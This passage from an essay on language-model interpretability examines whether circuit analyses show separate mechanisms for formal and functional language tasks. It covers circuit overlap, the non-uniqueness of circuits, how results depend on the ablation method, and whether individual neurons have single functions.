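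Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms, and that different formal tasks use different combinations of them. Several combinations may work for the same task, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Degeneracy counts against a module in the strict sense of a part that a task requires. This reading fits both sets of results. It supports the claim that formal tasks rely on some machinery that functional tasks use less, but not the claim that language depends on a single dedicated system.

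The results also give no reason to think that separation would make models better at reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with different degrees of separation and compare how well they reason.

### The feed-forward backbone

Every circuit in the study included all of the model's feed-forward layers. Of the edges that all the circuits shared, 69% connected one feed-forward layer to another, although the model has far more attention heads than feed-forward layers. These edges, which Hanna and colleagues call a backbone, ran through the whole depth of the network, so the overlap is not just a shared early stage that assembles words from tokens.

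The researchers' own figures suggest that the backbone (the edges common to all circuits) contributes little to the overlap, although they regard it as the main source. Removing it from every circuit lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The backbone cannot have more edges than the smallest circuit, so most of the edges that two larger circuits share must lie outside it. The English wording of the functional tasks does not explain the overlap either. When the researchers replaced the sentence about a war with *1842 < 18* and rewrote the other functional tasks similarly, the functional circuits in Llama-3-8B still overlapped slightly with the formal ones.

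Tasks that share the backbone may still be separate at a finer scale. The graph treats a whole feed-forward layer as one node, but a layer of Llama-3-8B contains more than 14,000 neurons, so grammar and arithmetic could use different neurons in the same layer. Han and colleagues found something similar when they compared the most important neurons for tasks in different domains. The shared backbone also makes it more likely that the separate heads for copying tokens and concepts rely on the same feed-forward layers.

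### Several circuits for one behaviour

Comparing circuits makes most sense if each task has only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation of a behaviour, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its answers perfectly.

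The researchers then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates. XOR can be computed in more than one way. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit was consistent with about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates, so this may offer little encouragement for language models. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

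One of the two replies Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict or control the behaviour. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to switch a behaviour off, but less helpful to someone inferring separate mechanisms, because two equally faithful circuits for grammar may overlap to very different degrees with a circuit for arithmetic.

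The other reply is that toy networks are a poor guide to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear at larger scales, but think anyone who expects this should show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the input text but not the task, they found circuits that had different structures but were functionally interchangeable. The paper therefore calls the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

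This finding offers reassurance that a mechanism exists, but it weakens any argument that two tasks use different mechanisms because their circuits overlap little. If one task can yield several circuits with different edges, two tasks with different edges may still share a mechanism. Researchers can allow for this by finding two circuits for the same task from different sets of examples. The overlap between those two circuits is a fairer baseline than a perfect score of 1 for comparing different tasks.

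However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and reports that the resulting circuits did not all function alike. Both results can be right because the two papers varied different things. New examples may lead to another version of the same mechanism, while a new method may lead to a different mechanism.

### Results that depend on the ablation

One of those choices is how to ablate, or replace, the activity outside the circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation could greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score. The score therefore partly reflects the researcher's method.

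*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's margin over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. By the usual controls, these neurons look like a mechanism for recalling capitals.

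Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The neurons' activity was almost the same whatever the question, with a typical value of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depended on this steady signal, but nothing indicated that the signal carried information about Paris or any other city. Zeroing the neurons was misleading in the same way as in the invented example of a neuron whose normal activity is about 10.

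Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with *Simba* instead of *Scar*. The right answer takes two steps, from the film to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. In a further experiment, Yavuz followed up this demonstration by writing 20 questions with two steps of this kind and testing three models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it had been when the model answered only the first step.

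The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse the preference.

A successful intervention on a group of neurons thus doesn't show that the group is indivisible, or that no other group could produce the effect. Activity borrowed from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin nearly to zero in a typical case, so part of the effect was general disruption. Borrowed activity passed a test that zeroing had failed in the capital experiment, but even here it did not isolate the information about Simba.

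### Tasks that suit the method

A circuit analysis needs pairs of inputs with the same number of tokens, a score that changes clearly between them and, preferably, an answer the model can give in one step. Long arguments and open-ended conversation don't fit this format. The functional tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study mostly require a model to recall a fact or find an item in the prompt, which is very different from the multi-step reasoning Mahowald and colleagues had in mind. The study also left out social reasoning, because models were generally poor at it.

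That omission points to a deeper problem in studying selective failure. A circuit explains how a model performs a task, so the method works best on tasks the model can already do. If a model always answers 1 when asked how many r's a word contains, a faithful circuit will show how it produces that answer but reveal little about counting. The models were unreliable even on some of the chosen tasks. They gave the right name in the Mary-and-John task only 55% to 79% of the time, and OLMo got 42% of the box questions right.

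Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failure by comparing questions the model answers correctly with similar ones it gets wrong. If the same circuit carries the right information in both cases, but a late component overrides it when the model answers wrongly, the failure comes from the override rather than a missing mechanism. If the information never appears in the circuit, a probe or a change of input can help show whether the model had it.

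### Whether each neuron has one job

Circuits made of neurons would be more fine-grained than circuits made of whole layers, but for years most researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that must represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so a single neuron helps represent unrelated concepts. If so, the circuits for two tasks may use the same neurons even if the tasks don't share a mechanism.

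In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers had misread this evidence. For instance, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis. Its best-known estimate is that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

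Goodfire followed it in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In one large model, keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the parts they tested raised the loss by just 2.9%. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the results depend on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss within the same limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Each neuron in a large model may be easy to describe, but a full account of one prediction would involve many more neurons than in a small model.

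Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

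A neuron with a single function can contribute to several tasks. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name *John* both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, but disabling it could impair knowledge of both computer security and the Bible. These subjects have only the name in common, but a researcher who tested no others might infer a shared mechanism for both.

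If most neurons have one job, the contents of a circuit will be easier to describe. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have already traced circuits directly through neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are extra networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler features. But even if each neuron has one job, the mechanisms for different tasks may not be separable. Two tasks may use the same neurons, and different sets of neurons may each be enough for the same task, as in Yavuz's experiment.

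### Behaviour, ablation and circuits compared

Each kind of evidence is more convincing when it predicts the result of another. Suppose the circuits for verb agreement and for capitals share some but not all of their edges. Disabling the edges found only in the agreement circuit should then harm agreement but not capitals, and disabling the shared edges should harm both. If the model still gets agreement right without the edges found only in that circuit, it has another way to do it, and the circuit was sufficient but not necessary.

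| | Behavioural pattern | Ablation pattern | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers observe | An intact model does well on one task and badly on another | Disabling a component harms one task and spares another | A small set of connections retains most of the model's performance on a task |
| What they assume | The tasks are comparable in input, difficulty and familiarity | The replacement activity is realistic, and no backup hides a loss | The corrupted input removes what the task requires and little else, and the search has not missed important edges |
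| Strongest conclusion allowed | One task makes demands that the other makes less or not at all | The model needs the component for one task and not for the other, under that kind of ablation | These connections are sufficient for the task, on inputs like those tested |
| Typical error | Mistaking a harder task or an unsuitable input for a missing part | Mistaking general damage for a specific function, or successful compensation for irrelevance | Mistaking one sufficient circuit for the only one, or low overlap for separate mechanisms |
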